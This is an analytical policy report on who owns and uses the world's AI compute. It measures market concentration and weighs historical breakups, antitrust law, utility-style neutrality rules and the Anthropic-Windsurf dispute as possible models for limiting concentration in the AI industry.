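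The estimate for Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, involves more guesswork. About 69% of Google's 5 million H100-equivalents were probably running. Google has said about half of its machine-learning compute serves its cloud business, whose customers include some users of DeepMind's models. The other half supports advertising, search and other products as well as DeepMind. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind used 46% of the running chips, or 1.58 million H100-equivalents. The estimate for Anthropic relies largely on a memo in which OpenAI, its competitor, told investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts.

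The table compares ownership with the median estimates of use in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The shares for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle are approximations based on their purchases from Nvidia and AMD and on Amazon's own chips, scaled so that the five hyperscalers total 71%.

| Company | Share of world AI compute owned, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents used by its AI developer |
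|---|---|---|
| Google | 25% | 1.58 million |
| Microsoft | about 17% | no estimate |
| Amazon | about 12% | no estimate |
| Meta | 12% | 1.00 million |
| Oracle | about 5% | no leading developer |
| CoreWeave | 4% | no leading developer |
| SpaceX (xAI) | 3% | 0.62 million |
| OpenAI | close to 0% | 1.74 million |
| Anthropic | close to 0% | 1.19 million |

Google ranks near the top in both ownership and use of compute, but the other companies in the two rankings differ. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle are among the largest owners, and none of them runs one of the five developers in the estimates of use. OpenAI is probably the largest user but would not appear on a list of owners. A limit on ownership would therefore restrict the companies that rent compute to OpenAI, but OpenAI could still rent from several of them.

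Rankings of compute by use and by ownership measure different kinds of power. The user decides what to train and whom to serve, so use is the better guide to who can build a leading model. Ownership is the better guide to who can shut a developer out, because the owner can refuse to renew a contract or give the next batch of chips to somebody else. But an owner may also depend on its customers. CoreWeave's two largest, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, supplied 65% of its revenue in early 2026, and losing either would seriously harm its business.

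The estimates for the five developers add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the world's running compute if installation takes three months. If it takes six months, the same total would be about 51%, but Google and Meta would then have had fewer chips running for their labs, so the actual share would be somewhat lower. Epoch AI concludes that the five probably had less than half. The rest runs recommendation systems, smaller developers' models, image generators and other workloads.

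This may not last. If OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% of the world's AI compute and their share grew by a third each year, they would have about 40% after two and a half years. Which of the two has more compute may also have changed since 2025. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that OpenAI's spending is growing more slowly, at about 3× a year.

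### A concentration index

Competition authorities often measure how concentrated a market is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of all firms' market shares in percentage points. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and ten equal firms score 1,000. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so a market with one dominant firm scores higher than one with several mid-sized firms.

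For the owners in the table, the squared shares sum to 25² + 17² + 12² + 12² + 5² + 4² + 3² = 1,252. The remaining 22% belongs to many smaller owners. If none holds more than CoreWeave's 4%, they add at most 88 points. The index is therefore roughly 1,250 to 1,340, about the same as for a market with eight equal owners. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800, so by this test AI compute is only moderately concentrated.

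The shares for Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle are approximate, but the index would fall by only about 70 points if each held a third of their combined total. Uncertainty about Google's share has a greater effect because that share is the largest. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Google's chips is 4.25 million to 5.85 million, or 21% to 29% of a 20 million total. Over that range alone, the index varies from about 1,100 to 1,500.

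The concentration index depends most on which firms are counted as part of the market. Among the five developers alone, shares of compute used give an index of about 2,200, which counts as highly concentrated. But any market of five firms scores at least 2,000, so most of that result comes from leaving everyone else out. Counting smaller developers and Chinese labs as serious competitors would give a much lower number.

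An index of ownership also leaves out long leases. Anthropic has rented all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, but the index would still count those chips as SpaceX's. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute on long-term contracts. In September 2026, the newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI*, put Anthropic's compute deals at $517 billion and OpenAI's at $750 billion. Contracts of that size can commit chips to one customer for years, during which a newcomer can't rent them.

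The index also doesn't distinguish chips that serve outside customers from those that a company keeps for itself. Oracle rents out most of its AI chips, while Meta had no cloud business in 2025, so a startup could rent compute from Oracle but not from Meta. Some chips are hard to put in either group. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models from its own data centres, using perhaps a quarter as much compute as OpenAI rents in total. Although OpenAI trained the models, it can't use those chips for its own research. The index leaves out the shares that cloud companies hold in AI developers, which may give them influence over a customer's plans.

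The index also leaves out governments. All seven owners in the table with a measurable share are American, so one government has legal authority over companies that own about 78% of the world's AI compute. If the index grouped owners by home country, the American share alone would contribute more than 6,000 points. American police and courts can also reach many of the chips themselves. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a foreign-policy think tank, reports that almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025.

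That authority extends to some chips abroad. The Commerce Department's rule of November 2026 closed a gap that had let Chinese companies rent Nvidia hardware in other countries, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware abroad*. Nvidia also has some control over chips it has already sold. It set a 51% non-Chinese quota for partners that rent out its chips overseas, according to Downing (2026), *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. Nvidia runs few large clusters of its own, so its share in an index of owners would be close to zero despite this control.

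### What a regulator would need to know

A regulator enforcing a limit would need to know how many chips of each type are at each site, whether they are running, and who owns them. Joint ownership makes chips harder to attribute. For example, outside investors own part of xAI's Colossus 2, but Epoch AI attributes all of it to xAI for simplicity. To judge who controls the chips, the regulator would also need the lease terms, including who can cancel, with how much notice, and who gets priority when capacity is short. It would also need to know how much of each company's compute trains new models and how much serves customers, which Google and Meta do not fully disclose.

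The US government has lacked enough of this information even where it had a reason to collect it. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a US agency was still working out how Chinese companies legally rented Nvidia chips overseas. An agency with the power to demand records could learn much more than Epoch AI can from revenue reports. But officials would also learn from those records which companies were preparing large training runs and which depended on a single provider, and a government could use that knowledge to pressure a company it disliked.

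The published estimates have changed a good deal as better evidence arrived. In January Epoch AI (2026) raised its estimate of the compute in Google's TPUs by 36% after experts questioned its assumptions about which versions Google was buying. In March it cut its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million because Amazon had disclosed a figure. In April Epoch AI (2026) found that it had not subtracted Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "other" category, which had inflated the world total by about 5%. Removing the double-counted chips is enough to raise the five hyperscalers' share from Epoch AI's original estimate of about two thirds to 70%.

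The remaining errors are larger in estimates of compute use than in estimates of ownership. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the chips Google owns runs from 15% below the median to 17% above it. The interval for the compute DeepMind uses runs from 36% below to 61% above, and Epoch AI (2026) acknowledges that some of the ranges behind it involved guesswork. If a law applied to anyone with more than a quarter of the world's AI compute, we could not tell from these figures whether it applied to Google.

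## Historical evidence from breakups and forced licensing

For more than a century, governments have occasionally broken up dominant companies or forced them to share their technology. In a few cases, economists have compared the affected technologies with similar unaffected ones, which gives some idea of what would have happened without the intervention. The companies in these studies sold telephones, oil and chemicals. Most of the cases come from American antitrust law, which has since become harder to use against a company merely because it is large.

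### Free licences to Bell's patents

In the 1950s the American telephone company AT&T and its subsidiaries, known together as the Bell System, controlled 85% of the country's local telephone facilities and 98% of its long-distance ones. AT&T's local companies bought their equipment from its manufacturing subsidiary, Western Electric, which built on research from the Bell System's laboratory, Bell Labs. The US government sued in 1949 to separate Western Electric from AT&T. They settled in January 1956 through a consent decree, which is an agreement enforced by a court. AT&T kept Western Electric, but it had to stay out of every business except telecommunications and license all its existing patents for free to almost anyone who asked.

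The decree opened up 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all US patents in force. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) matched 4,533 of them with about 70,000 patents from other owners that had the same publication year, technology class and number of early citations. New patents have to cite the older ones they build on, so citations give a rough count of follow-on inventions. Citations to the two groups moved together until 1954. Over the first five years of the licensing, other companies cited the Bell patents 17% more than the comparison predicts, or about 1,000 extra times. The increase was 32% among start-ups and individual inventors but about 6% among large, old companies, perhaps because small firms had found it harder to negotiate a licence. The American Economic Association's *Antitrust and innovation* (2021) puts the value of the additional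 patents at up to $5.8 billion.

But innovation did not increase in telecommunications equipment, the market the government had sued over. Rivals could now use Bell's inventions to make telephones, but Bell's local companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect anyone else's telephones.

The study's main weakness is that the decree both made Bell license its patents for free and banned it from entering other industries. Watzinger and colleagues attribute the increase to the free licences, since Bell was not active in those industries anyway. But the ban may also have encouraged start-ups, because they no longer had to fear Bell as a future competitor. Citations are also a noisy measure, since patent examiners add some of them.

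The government's military needs shaped the settlement. The Defense Department relied on Bell Labs for research and lobbied against breaking up AT&T. The Secretary of Defense wrote that splitting off Western Electric would be "contrary to the vital interests of our nation", and the Attorney General invited AT&T to suggest concessions that would do it no real harm.

### The breakup of the Bell System

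The Justice Department sued AT&T again in 1974. This time the official in charge, William Baxter, resisted pressure from the Defense Department and the Reagan administration to settle. AT&T agreed in 1982 to give up its local telephone companies, which became seven independent regional companies on January 1, 1984. The regional companies had to connect all long-distance providers on equal terms and could not make equipment.

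Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, compared 232 narrow technology groups in which Bell had regularly patented with 6,144 related groups in which it had not. Patenting in the two sets followed similar trends until 1982. After that, American inventors filed 19% more patents a year in Bell's fields than expected from the related groups (95% confidence interval 7% to 31%), or about 1,065 extra patents a year. The local telephone companies had begun buying more equipment from other suppliers, and Western Electric's share of their purchases fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986. The number of American firms making telephone equipment rose from 259 to 403 in five years.

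Many people had worried that the breakup would ruin Bell Labs. To test this, Watzinger and Schnitzer built a "synthetic Bell", a weighted mix of IBM, Kodak and General Electric whose patenting had tracked Bell's before the breakup. Bell's successors filed about 107 fewer patents a year than this mix, a shortfall equal to 24% of Bell's yearly average from 1970 to 1981. In a similar comparison, the successors filed more of the highly cited patents, so the loss seems to have been mostly in less important work. The data stop in 1990, so they don't cover the years after AT&T spun off Bell Labs in 1996, when it shrank a good deal.

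Bell's fields might have grown quickly in the 1980s anyway, as digital electronics improved. Watzinger and Schnitzer compare only closely related technologies, which reduces this problem but can't remove it. They also found a similar effect after the US government broke up Standard Oil in 1911. Patenting in oil technologies rose by 15% relative to comparable fields. Both companies had used their control of a bottleneck (local telephone lines for Bell, oil transport for Standard Oil) to shut out rivals. Even so, *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech We Should Look Back to AT&T* (ProMarket, 2023), the researchers' own summary, cautions that breakups can be enormously costly and that there is little evidence about them.

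The breakup also gave one judge a lot of power. Harold Greene, who approved the decree, supervised what the regional companies could sell until Congress replaced the decree in 1996. The companies then began to merge, and in 2005 one of them bought AT&T.

### The breakup of IG Farben

Before the Second World War, IG Farben was the world's largest chemical company and accounted for up to 16.5% of German inventors' chemical patents. It supplied the Nazi war effort and used slave labour at Auschwitz. The Allies wanted to break it up for political reasons. The law professor Crane notes in *De-Nazifying by De-Cartelizing* that President Roosevelt called Germany's cartels weapons of economic warfare and that the Justice Department wanted to split IG Farben at the very least. By 1952 the Western Allies had divided it into BASF, Bayer, Hoechst and about a dozen smaller companies, largely along the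 borders of their occupation zones.

This history is useful to researchers because the borders had little to do with which technologies were promising. *Competition and Innovation* (Poege, 2022) compares 135 chemical technology classes by how much the breakup reduced the concentration of patents in each, measured with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which the previous section applied to compute. Dividing IG Farben's prewar patents among its successors lowers the index from 5,910 to 1,582 in indigo-based dyes, for example, but only from 253 to 107 in drug development. After 1952, a class in which the index fell by 200 points had about 77% more patents, weighted by quality, than a class that the breakup did not affect. Companies unconnected to IG Farben accounted for most of the increase. *Discussion of "Competition and Innovation"* (Ederer, 2021), a set of slides on an earlier version of the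 study, adds that new suppliers entered and prices fell.

The 77% effect is very large, and bombing, the dismantling of factories, the seizure of German patents abroad and the division of the country all affected the chemical industry in the same period. Poege controls for several of these and points out that the gap opened only after the breakup, but an unmeasured factor could still account for part of the gap. The successors also received free licences to IG Farben's old patents, so the study measures the combined effect of the breakup and the shared technology. Poege doubts whether the result extends to platform industries, in which a service becomes more useful as more people use it.

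Other evidence suggests that consolidation can speed up innovation. The economist Pierpaolo Creanza studied the wave of mergers that swept American industry around 1900, after a depression had set off severe price competition. The mergers sped up breakthroughs in fields close to the scientific frontier, such as chemistry and electronics, and slowed them elsewhere, for a net gain of 13% between 1905 and 1940. AI is presumably closer to the first group. A large company may be able to pay for research that the companies it is split into could not, although IG Farben's successors were still very large.

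### Aluminium plants for Alcoa's rivals

The sale of American aluminium plants after the Second World War is closer to a limit on compute than patent licensing is, because it spread productive capacity. The evidence is a case history without a controlled comparison. Before the war, the Aluminum Company of America (Alcoa) controlled more than 90% of the market for new aluminium. During the war the government paid for many new plants, several of which Alcoa built and ran. In 1945 an appeals court ruled that Alcoa had illegally monopolised the market, but it postponed the remedy until the government had disposed of its plants.

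Congress had told officials to sell surplus factories in a way that encouraged competition, so they offered the aluminium plants cheaply to two newer producers, Reynolds and Kaiser. Time's *Aluminum Kaiser Buys* reported that Kaiser paid $36 million for plants that had cost $90 million. By 1948 Alcoa's share of domestic production had fallen to 52%, with Reynolds at 27% and Kaiser at 21%, according to Judge John Knox's remedy opinion in *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (Knox, 1950). The historian George David Smith describes the result as an oligopoly, a market with a few large sellers.

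The government then asked Knox to break up Alcoa's own plants too, and he refused. Alcoa had only one plant for refining ore that could match its rivals' costs. Few experienced managers worked outside Alcoa, Reynolds and Kaiser, and Alcoa's research department had 762 employees against about 88 at the other two combined. Knox thought a new company formed from part of Alcoa might soon fail.

Knox did separate Alcoa from Aluminium Limited, a Canadian producer. Alcoa had set up Limited in 1928 and given Limited's shares to Alcoa's shareholders, so the same few families owned close to a majority of both companies, and two brothers ran them. Knox saw no need for proof that the families had used this position to hold back competition. He ordered them to sell their shares in one company or the other. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Judgment on Stock Disposal* (1951) dealt with how the individual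 defendants who owned shares in both should carry out the sale.

We can't tell how much of the rivals' success came from the cheap plants, because demand for aluminium was growing and the government helped again during the Korean War. In *United States v. Aluminum Company of America*, a later ruling in the same case, Cashin (1957) describes how the government promised to buy up to five years of output from new plants and let producers write off most of the cost in five years. Alcoa, Reynolds and Kaiser all expanded under this programme, and a fourth producer, Anaconda, entered with the tax relief alone.

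The programme was politically easier than a compute cap would be, because the government already owned the plants, but it still let officials choose who would become a major producer. They also changed their minds in 1948, when the head of the disposal agency agreed to sell one of the plants to Alcoa itself because the military was short of aluminium. The Justice Department considered the sale illegal, but Knox let it go ahead.

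### What US antitrust law can reach

Section 2 of the Sherman Act of 1890 makes it illegal to monopolise a market. Since *United States v. Grinnell* (1966), a plaintiff has had to prove that the company has monopoly power, meaning the power to control prices or exclude competitors, in a defined market. The plaintiff must also prove that the company gained or kept that power through something other than a better product, business skill or luck. Paying phone makers to shut out a rival search engine may meet this second condition, but inventing a better search engine does not.

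Holding a large share of the world's compute would probably not meet the first condition. In the 1945 Alcoa ruling, Judge Learned Hand thought that 90% of a market was enough for a monopoly, 60% was doubtful and 33% was clearly too little. Google has about 25% of AI compute. Courts also define markets around things that companies sell, and many of Google's chips serve only Google. A developer with the strongest model may have several competitors whose models are nearly as good. If it uses that model only in-house, there are no sales to calculate a market share from.

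The Supreme Court held in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) that a company may lawfully have monopoly power and charge monopoly prices as long as it doesn't use anticompetitive conduct. The law was stricter in 1950, when Knox read recent precedents to mean that monopoly power was some indication of illegality even if its owner never abused it. A company without a monopoly can be liable for attempting to get one, but the plaintiff must prove anticompetitive conduct, a specific intent to monopolise and a dangerous probability of success. Buying chips to keep them from rivals might qualify as such an attempt, but buying them to train a larger model would not.

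Proving a violation doesn't guarantee a breakup. In 2001 an appeals court agreed that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly but threw out an order to split the company, partly because a breakup needs a clear causal link between the illegal conduct and the company's dominance. According to Watzinger and Schnitzer, the Bell System was the only monopolist the US had broken up under Section 2 in 100 years. They mentioned that people were discussing breakups in pending cases against Google and Facebook. Facebook's owner, Meta, won its case in November 2025 because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had not proved that Meta still had a monopoly.

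Merger law is easier to use because it applies to predicted harm. Section 7 of the Clayton Act bars a company from buying shares or assets if the effect may be to substantially lessen competition. Under the 2023 merger guidelines, the federal antitrust agencies presume harm if a merger raises the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration by more than 100 points and leaves either the index above 1,800 or the merged company with more than 30% of the market.

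These thresholds would allow a lot of consolidation in compute. When two companies merge, the index rises by twice the product of their shares. If Microsoft, with about 17% of AI compute, bought Amazon, with about 12%, the index would rise by 408 points to between 1,660 and 1,750. The merged company would own 29%, and neither presumption would apply. The agencies would surely challenge the deal anyway, because the two companies compete directly in the narrower market of cloud computing. But merger thresholds are a poor measure of control over compute as a whole, and they don't apply at all to a company that grows by ordering chips and building its own data centres.

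### Partnerships and cross-shareholdings

Cloud companies have mostly bought minority stakes in AI developers instead of taking them over. In January 2025 the FTC's staff published *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and of Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The FTC had used its legal power to demand non-public documents. The staff found that the cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion in total and had received varying combinations of shares, a cut of revenue, rights to be consulted and some exclusive rights. The developers had to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services.

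The staff saw three main risks to competition. Other developers might find it harder to get compute and engineers, the cloud companies' partner developers might find it difficult to switch to another cloud, and the cloud companies might learn sensitive information about those partners' technology and business. The report did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. It is good evidence of what the contracts contained, but it doesn't measure whether the partnerships made other developers worse off.

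The most concrete proposal to undo such a stake came from the Justice Department. In November 2024, it asked the court in its search case against Google to make the company sell its investments in AI companies, including Anthropic. Anthropic objected that a forced sale would make it harder to raise money. In March 2025, the department dropped the demand and asked only for advance notice of future investments.

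A similar order could make Microsoft sell its stake in OpenAI, which was about 27% after OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. In 1957 the Supreme Court ruled that the chemical company du Pont had violated the Clayton Act by holding 23% of General Motors, a major customer, although it had bought the shares about 40 years earlier. A lower court then let du Pont keep the shares but passed most of the votes on to du Pont's own shareholders. The Supreme Court rejected this in 1961 and ordered a full sale. To use this precedent against Microsoft, the government would still have to show likely harm to competition. Britain's competition authority decided in March 2025 that it couldn't review the partnership as a merger, because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but had not gained control of it.

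Forcing Microsoft to sell its OpenAI shares might not reduce its influence much, because much of that influence came from contracts. Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in 2024, and OpenAI's non-profit foundation appoints the directors. Under the October 2025 agreement, OpenAI committed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft kept rights to use OpenAI's technology until 2032. A sale of shares would leave both terms in place unless the order also cancelled them. Few investors other than large technology companies, sovereign wealth funds and big asset managers could afford to buy a stake of that size.

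### The Google search remedies

The Google search case is the best recent guide to what a court will do after the government wins an antitrust suit. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in internet search, mainly by paying Apple and others to make it the default search engine. The Justice Department asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser. In September 2025 he refused, and he let Google keep paying for default placement. But he banned exclusive contracts for search, Chrome and Google's AI app, Gemini, and ordered Google to share some of its search index and user search data with qualified competitors. The rise of AI chatbots gave him reasons for both leniency and restrictions, since chatbots were new competition for Google in search, but Google could also promote Gemini with the same kind of contracts it had used for search.

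The judgment was to last six years. Google appealed in January 2026 and the government cross-appealed in February, so the appeals court may change the terms.

The data-sharing order resembles the 1956 Bell decree because both give rivals an input that the dominant company had kept to itself. But nearly any applicant could license Bell's patents, while a company that wants Google's data must convince the government that it can keep the data secure, has a real plan to compete and poses no risk to national security. Officials, advised by a technical committee, therefore have some power to decide who may challenge Google. An administration could use that power to favour one AI company over another.

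### What carries over to AI

Bell's patents were already public, so it lost income from the free licences but no secrets. Model weights are valuable to a developer partly because nobody else has them. To license them, the developer has to hand over a copy, which it can't reliably get back, or run the model for the other company. A chip can't work for two companies at the same time, so a rule that gives rivals access to a data centre takes capacity away from its owner, much as a rule for sharing Alcoa's plants would have done.

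The 1956 decree is still a useful warning about remedies that cover only one input. If a court forced a cloud company to license its best model, a rival that rented compute from that company might be no better off than the manufacturers whose telephones Bell refused to connect. The 1984 breakup worked better, probably because it changed who bought the equipment. That is the argument for separating cloud computing from AI development, or for requiring cloud companies to treat all developers alike.

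Whether a company can be divided depends on what it owns. IG Farben had at least 25 research laboratories and made many of the same chemicals at several sites, so its successors could compete from the start. Alcoa was harder to divide because it had only one efficient refinery and one research department. An AI developer is in some ways easier to divide than either, since each successor could start with a full copy of the weights. The research staff and the compute are harder to divide. A training run that takes three months on a million chips would take a successor with half the chips about six months, and by then an undivided competitor might be well ahead.

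People who worry about AI may not want the faster innovation that counts as success in these studies. A 19% increase in patents was good for telephone customers, but a similar increase in the pace of AI research, spread over more companies, could leave less time for safety work and give a regulator more laboratories to watch.

None of the studies measures political power. The Allies broke up IG Farben because of its political influence, but Poege counts its successors' patents and doesn't measure their influence on the West German government. A study of power would have to compare measures such as lobbying, government contracts or how often officials gave way to the company, before and after the breakup. Several competing companies plausibly have less influence than one dominant company, but they may also lobby together for what they all want.

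Breakups also tend to leave the same people owning the separate companies. Standard Oil's shareholders received shares in every successor in 1911, and John D. Rockefeller remained a leading shareholder in the separate companies. IG Farben's shareholders also received shares in every successor. In the earlier example, the founder has 15 of the company's 100 shares and 63.8% of the votes. If a court split that company in two and gave every shareholder the same shares in both halves, the founder would control both companies, with 63.8% of the votes in each. To prevent this, the court would have to make the founder choose between them, as Knox did with the owners of Alcoa.

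## The record of public-utility rules

Public-utility rules restrict how a company may treat its customers, without breaking it up or taking its owners' shares. English courts made innkeepers take in travellers as early as the fourteenth century, and American governments later imposed similar duties on railways, telephone companies and banks. Some lawyers now want to extend these rules to AI companies.

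### Natural monopoly

The usual reason for such rules is natural monopoly. Suppose the pipes under a town cost $10 million a year to finance and maintain, and pumping water costs another $50 a year for each of 50,000 households. One company can supply everyone for $250 per household. Two companies that each laid pipes and served half the town would need $450 per household. A second set of pipes would be wasteful, but without one the first company could charge nearly $450 without attracting a competitor that expected to win half the town.

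AI models also cost a lot to create and much less to supply to one more customer. The law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) argue in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* that machine learning has features of a natural monopoly even under a narrow economic definition. Suppose a model costs $5 billion to train and $100 a year to run for each customer. With 50 million customers, one developer would need $200 from each to break even, and two developers would need $300. With 500 million customers, the figures are $110 and $120, so a second developer adds little to the cost. But if the training cost grows tenfold along with the market, the gap is $100 again.

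So far the market for models looks like an oligopoly with a changing leader. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) cites estimates by Menlo Ventures, an investment firm with a stake in Anthropic, of what businesses spend on access to models through an API, the interface that lets outside software send requests to a model. Anthropic had 40% of this spending, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% and Meta 8%. These shares give a concentration index of about 2,830, well above the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market. At the end of 2023, OpenAI led with half the market.

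Compute fits the theory less well, because a second data centre costs about as much as the first. The case for utility rules on compute depends more on how hard it is for customers to switch suppliers, and on the conflict of interest when a supplier competes with its own customers.

### The four tools in other industries

A duty to serve obliges a company to supply anyone who accepts its standard terms, sometimes including competitors. In the 2000s, the British telephone company BT kept ownership of its local lines, but regulators made it rent them to rival internet providers, who installed their own equipment in BT's exchanges. *Unbundling the Incumbent* (Nardotto, Valletti and Verboven, 2015) found that the rivals' entry increased the number of households with broadband only in the early years, but kept improving the quality of service. Competition from cable companies with their own networks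 improved both take-up and quality.

Neutrality rules require similar terms for similar customers. The best-known example is net neutrality, which stops internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. Briglauer and colleagues compared 32 rich countries in *Net Neutrality and High-Speed Broadband Networks* (2023) and estimated that strict rules cut investment in fibre-optic networks by 22–25%. Christopher Hooton, who had worked for a trade group of internet companies, found no effect on American investment in *Testing the Economics of the Net Neutrality Debate* (2020). Neither result is conclusive, because countries that adopt neutrality rules may differ in other ways. Neither study measures the benefit that supporters expect, a fair chance for new online services.

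The traditional American method of price control can give utilities an incentive to overinvest. A utility may collect *C* + *sK* a year, where *C* is its running costs, *K* is the value of its plant and *s* is the rate of return that the regulator allows. If investors would accept a lower rate *r*, the owners gain (*s* − *r*)*K* a year, which grows with the plant. With an allowed return of 10% and a required return of 7%, an extra $1 billion of plant is worth $30 million a year to the owners, whether or not customers need the plant. The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson worked out this incentive in 1962.

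Steve Cicala's *When Does Regulation Distort Costs?* (2015) examined the effects of price control on power stations after some American states had ended it. Coal plants in those states went on to pay about 12% less for coal than matched plants elsewhere, and they cut sulphur emissions using methods that needed less capital. For data centres, the same kind of price control could reward an owner for buying more chips, which would defeat the purpose of a limit on compute.

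Structural separation, which bans a supplier from competing with its own customers, has a mixed record. Innovation increased in Bell's fields after the 1984 breakup. But some American states banned oil refiners from running their own petrol stations, and Michael Vita, an economist at the FTC, estimated in 2000 that these bans raised petrol prices by 2.6 cents a gallon. The results may differ because Bell controlled the only telephone line into most homes, while a petrol station could usually buy from another refiner. Separating cloud computing from AI development would therefore help most if developers had few other places to rent chips.

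All four tools give power to a regulator, whom the company has a strong incentive to win over. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit, which economists call capture. In an extreme case, the Ohio electricity company FirstEnergy admitted in 2021 that it had paid $4.3 million to the man about to become the state's top utility regulator, in return for official help. Capture is usually legal and harder to see. Cicala thinks it explains part of the high coal prices, since regulated plants bought less from the most productive mines.

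How a state chooses its regulators seems to matter. Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate found in 2003 that household electricity prices were lower in American states with elected utility regulators than in states where politicians appointed them. An elected AI regulator might resist AI companies better, but could also be more willing to punish an unpopular company.

### An antimonopoly programme for AI

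Narechania and Sitaraman divide the AI industry into four layers. Chips are at the bottom. Nvidia designs most of the leading ones, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. Above chips is cloud computing, which Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate. The model layer includes training data, the models themselves and access to them, either through downloaded weights or an API. Applications such as chatbots are at the top. New ones appear constantly, but Narechania and Sitaraman point out that they depend on an oligopoly in the layers below.

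Their remedies include utility rules, industrial policy, publicly owned alternatives and cooperative governance, which suit different layers of the industry. A duty to serve would not create a competitor to TSMC, so subsidies for new factories make more sense for chip production. In cloud computing, separation would make Google choose between renting out chips and developing Gemini, while a neutrality rule would let it do both if it gave other developers comparable terms. In the model layer, neutrality would protect the companies that build applications, which would mostly benefit from the programme without needing to be put under such rules themselves.

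Narechania and Sitaraman prefer rules set in advance over antitrust suits brought after the harm. The Google search case supports them on speed, since the remedies came almost five years after the lawsuit. But a court has to hear evidence about a company's conduct before restricting it. A regulator with advance rules can act on much less evidence, which makes the rules faster but also easier to misuse.

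### The AI Neutrality proposal

The most detailed plan for the model layer is a draft law that Ramzanali and Rajan published in January 2026 through the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research group at Vanderbilt University. It would cover developers that sell access to foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other companies build applications on. It would ban "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" between "similarly situated customers", a rule modelled on the Communications Act of 1934, which governed the Bell System.

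The test covers prices, access, speed, reliability, usage limits and the model versions a customer can get. It applies when the favoured customer is part of the developer, or when either company has invested in the other. A developer could still sell faster service at a higher price, as long as the choice of tiers did not become a way to discriminate.

The draft would ban some practices whether or not anyone proved discrimination under the general test. A developer could not require customers to buy an unrelated product along with a model or charge them for switching to a competitor. It also could not use confidential information from a customer's application to build a competing one, or put its affiliates first when computing capacity ran short. FTC staff had found a similar practice at a large cloud company, which gave a start-up lower priority for chips to supply a partner that developed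 models. The draft would also make developers publish their prices and their policies on service quality and refusing customers.

There are exceptions for companies that a foreign adversary controls, companies on sanctions lists, and companies that the federal government has identified as national security or law enforcement risks. The last exception gives the government some power over customers, because an official who identified a company as a risk would release every developer from the duty to treat it fairly. Another clause is apparently meant to let developers act against fraud and security threats, but as drafted it only states that the law does not require them to. That gives weaker protection to a developer that cuts off a suspected criminal and then faces a complaint.

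The draft also has some larger gaps. Its definition of a foundation model covers almost any software that produces outputs from inputs by statistical methods, with no size threshold, so a two-person company that sells a spam filter might have to comply. The draft requires developers to treat customers alike but imposes no general duty to serve. The neutrality rule therefore wouldn't apply to a developer's best model if the developer kept it for its own research, and a developer that disliked the rule could close its API and sell only finished applications.

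Ramzanali and Rajan do not settle on an enforcer but suggest the FTC, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) or a new agency, perhaps with lawsuits by states and private parties. They want Congress to act because an FTC rule would certainly be challenged in court and voluntary promises tend to be weak. The history of net neutrality supports their preference for a statute. The FCC adopted strong rules in 2015, repealed them in 2017 after a change of president and restored them in 2024. An appeals court struck them down in January 2025.

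### Anthropic and Windsurf

The proposal's main example is Windsurf, a start-up that makes a tool for writing software. Windsurf didn't train the leading models it offered and relied heavily on Anthropic's Claude. By April 2025 it had annualised revenue of $100 million, and OpenAI was in talks to buy it for about $3 billion. In early May, the press reported a deal. Less than a month later, Anthropic gave Windsurf under five days' notice that it would end most of the start-up's direct access to Claude. Some of Windsurf's users left for competitors.

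Anthropic gave two reasons for the cut-off. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the company was "prioritizing capacity for sustainable partnerships". Two days after the cut-off became public, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that Anthropic wanted to support customers who would keep working with it, and that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Ramzanali and Rajan add a motive that Anthropic did not mention, which is that its own coding product, Claude Code, competes with Windsurf.

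The stated reasons have some basis. Anthropic was short of compute, and companies normally favour long-term customers when they ration something scarce. OpenAI could also have learned a good deal about Claude from the traffic of a subsidiary that used it every day. But OpenAI did not yet own Windsurf, and the deal fell through. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and other leaders in a $2.4 billion arrangement, and the start-up Cognition bought the rest of the company. Windsurf later offered Claude again, and by the end of 2025 its default model was based on Claude.

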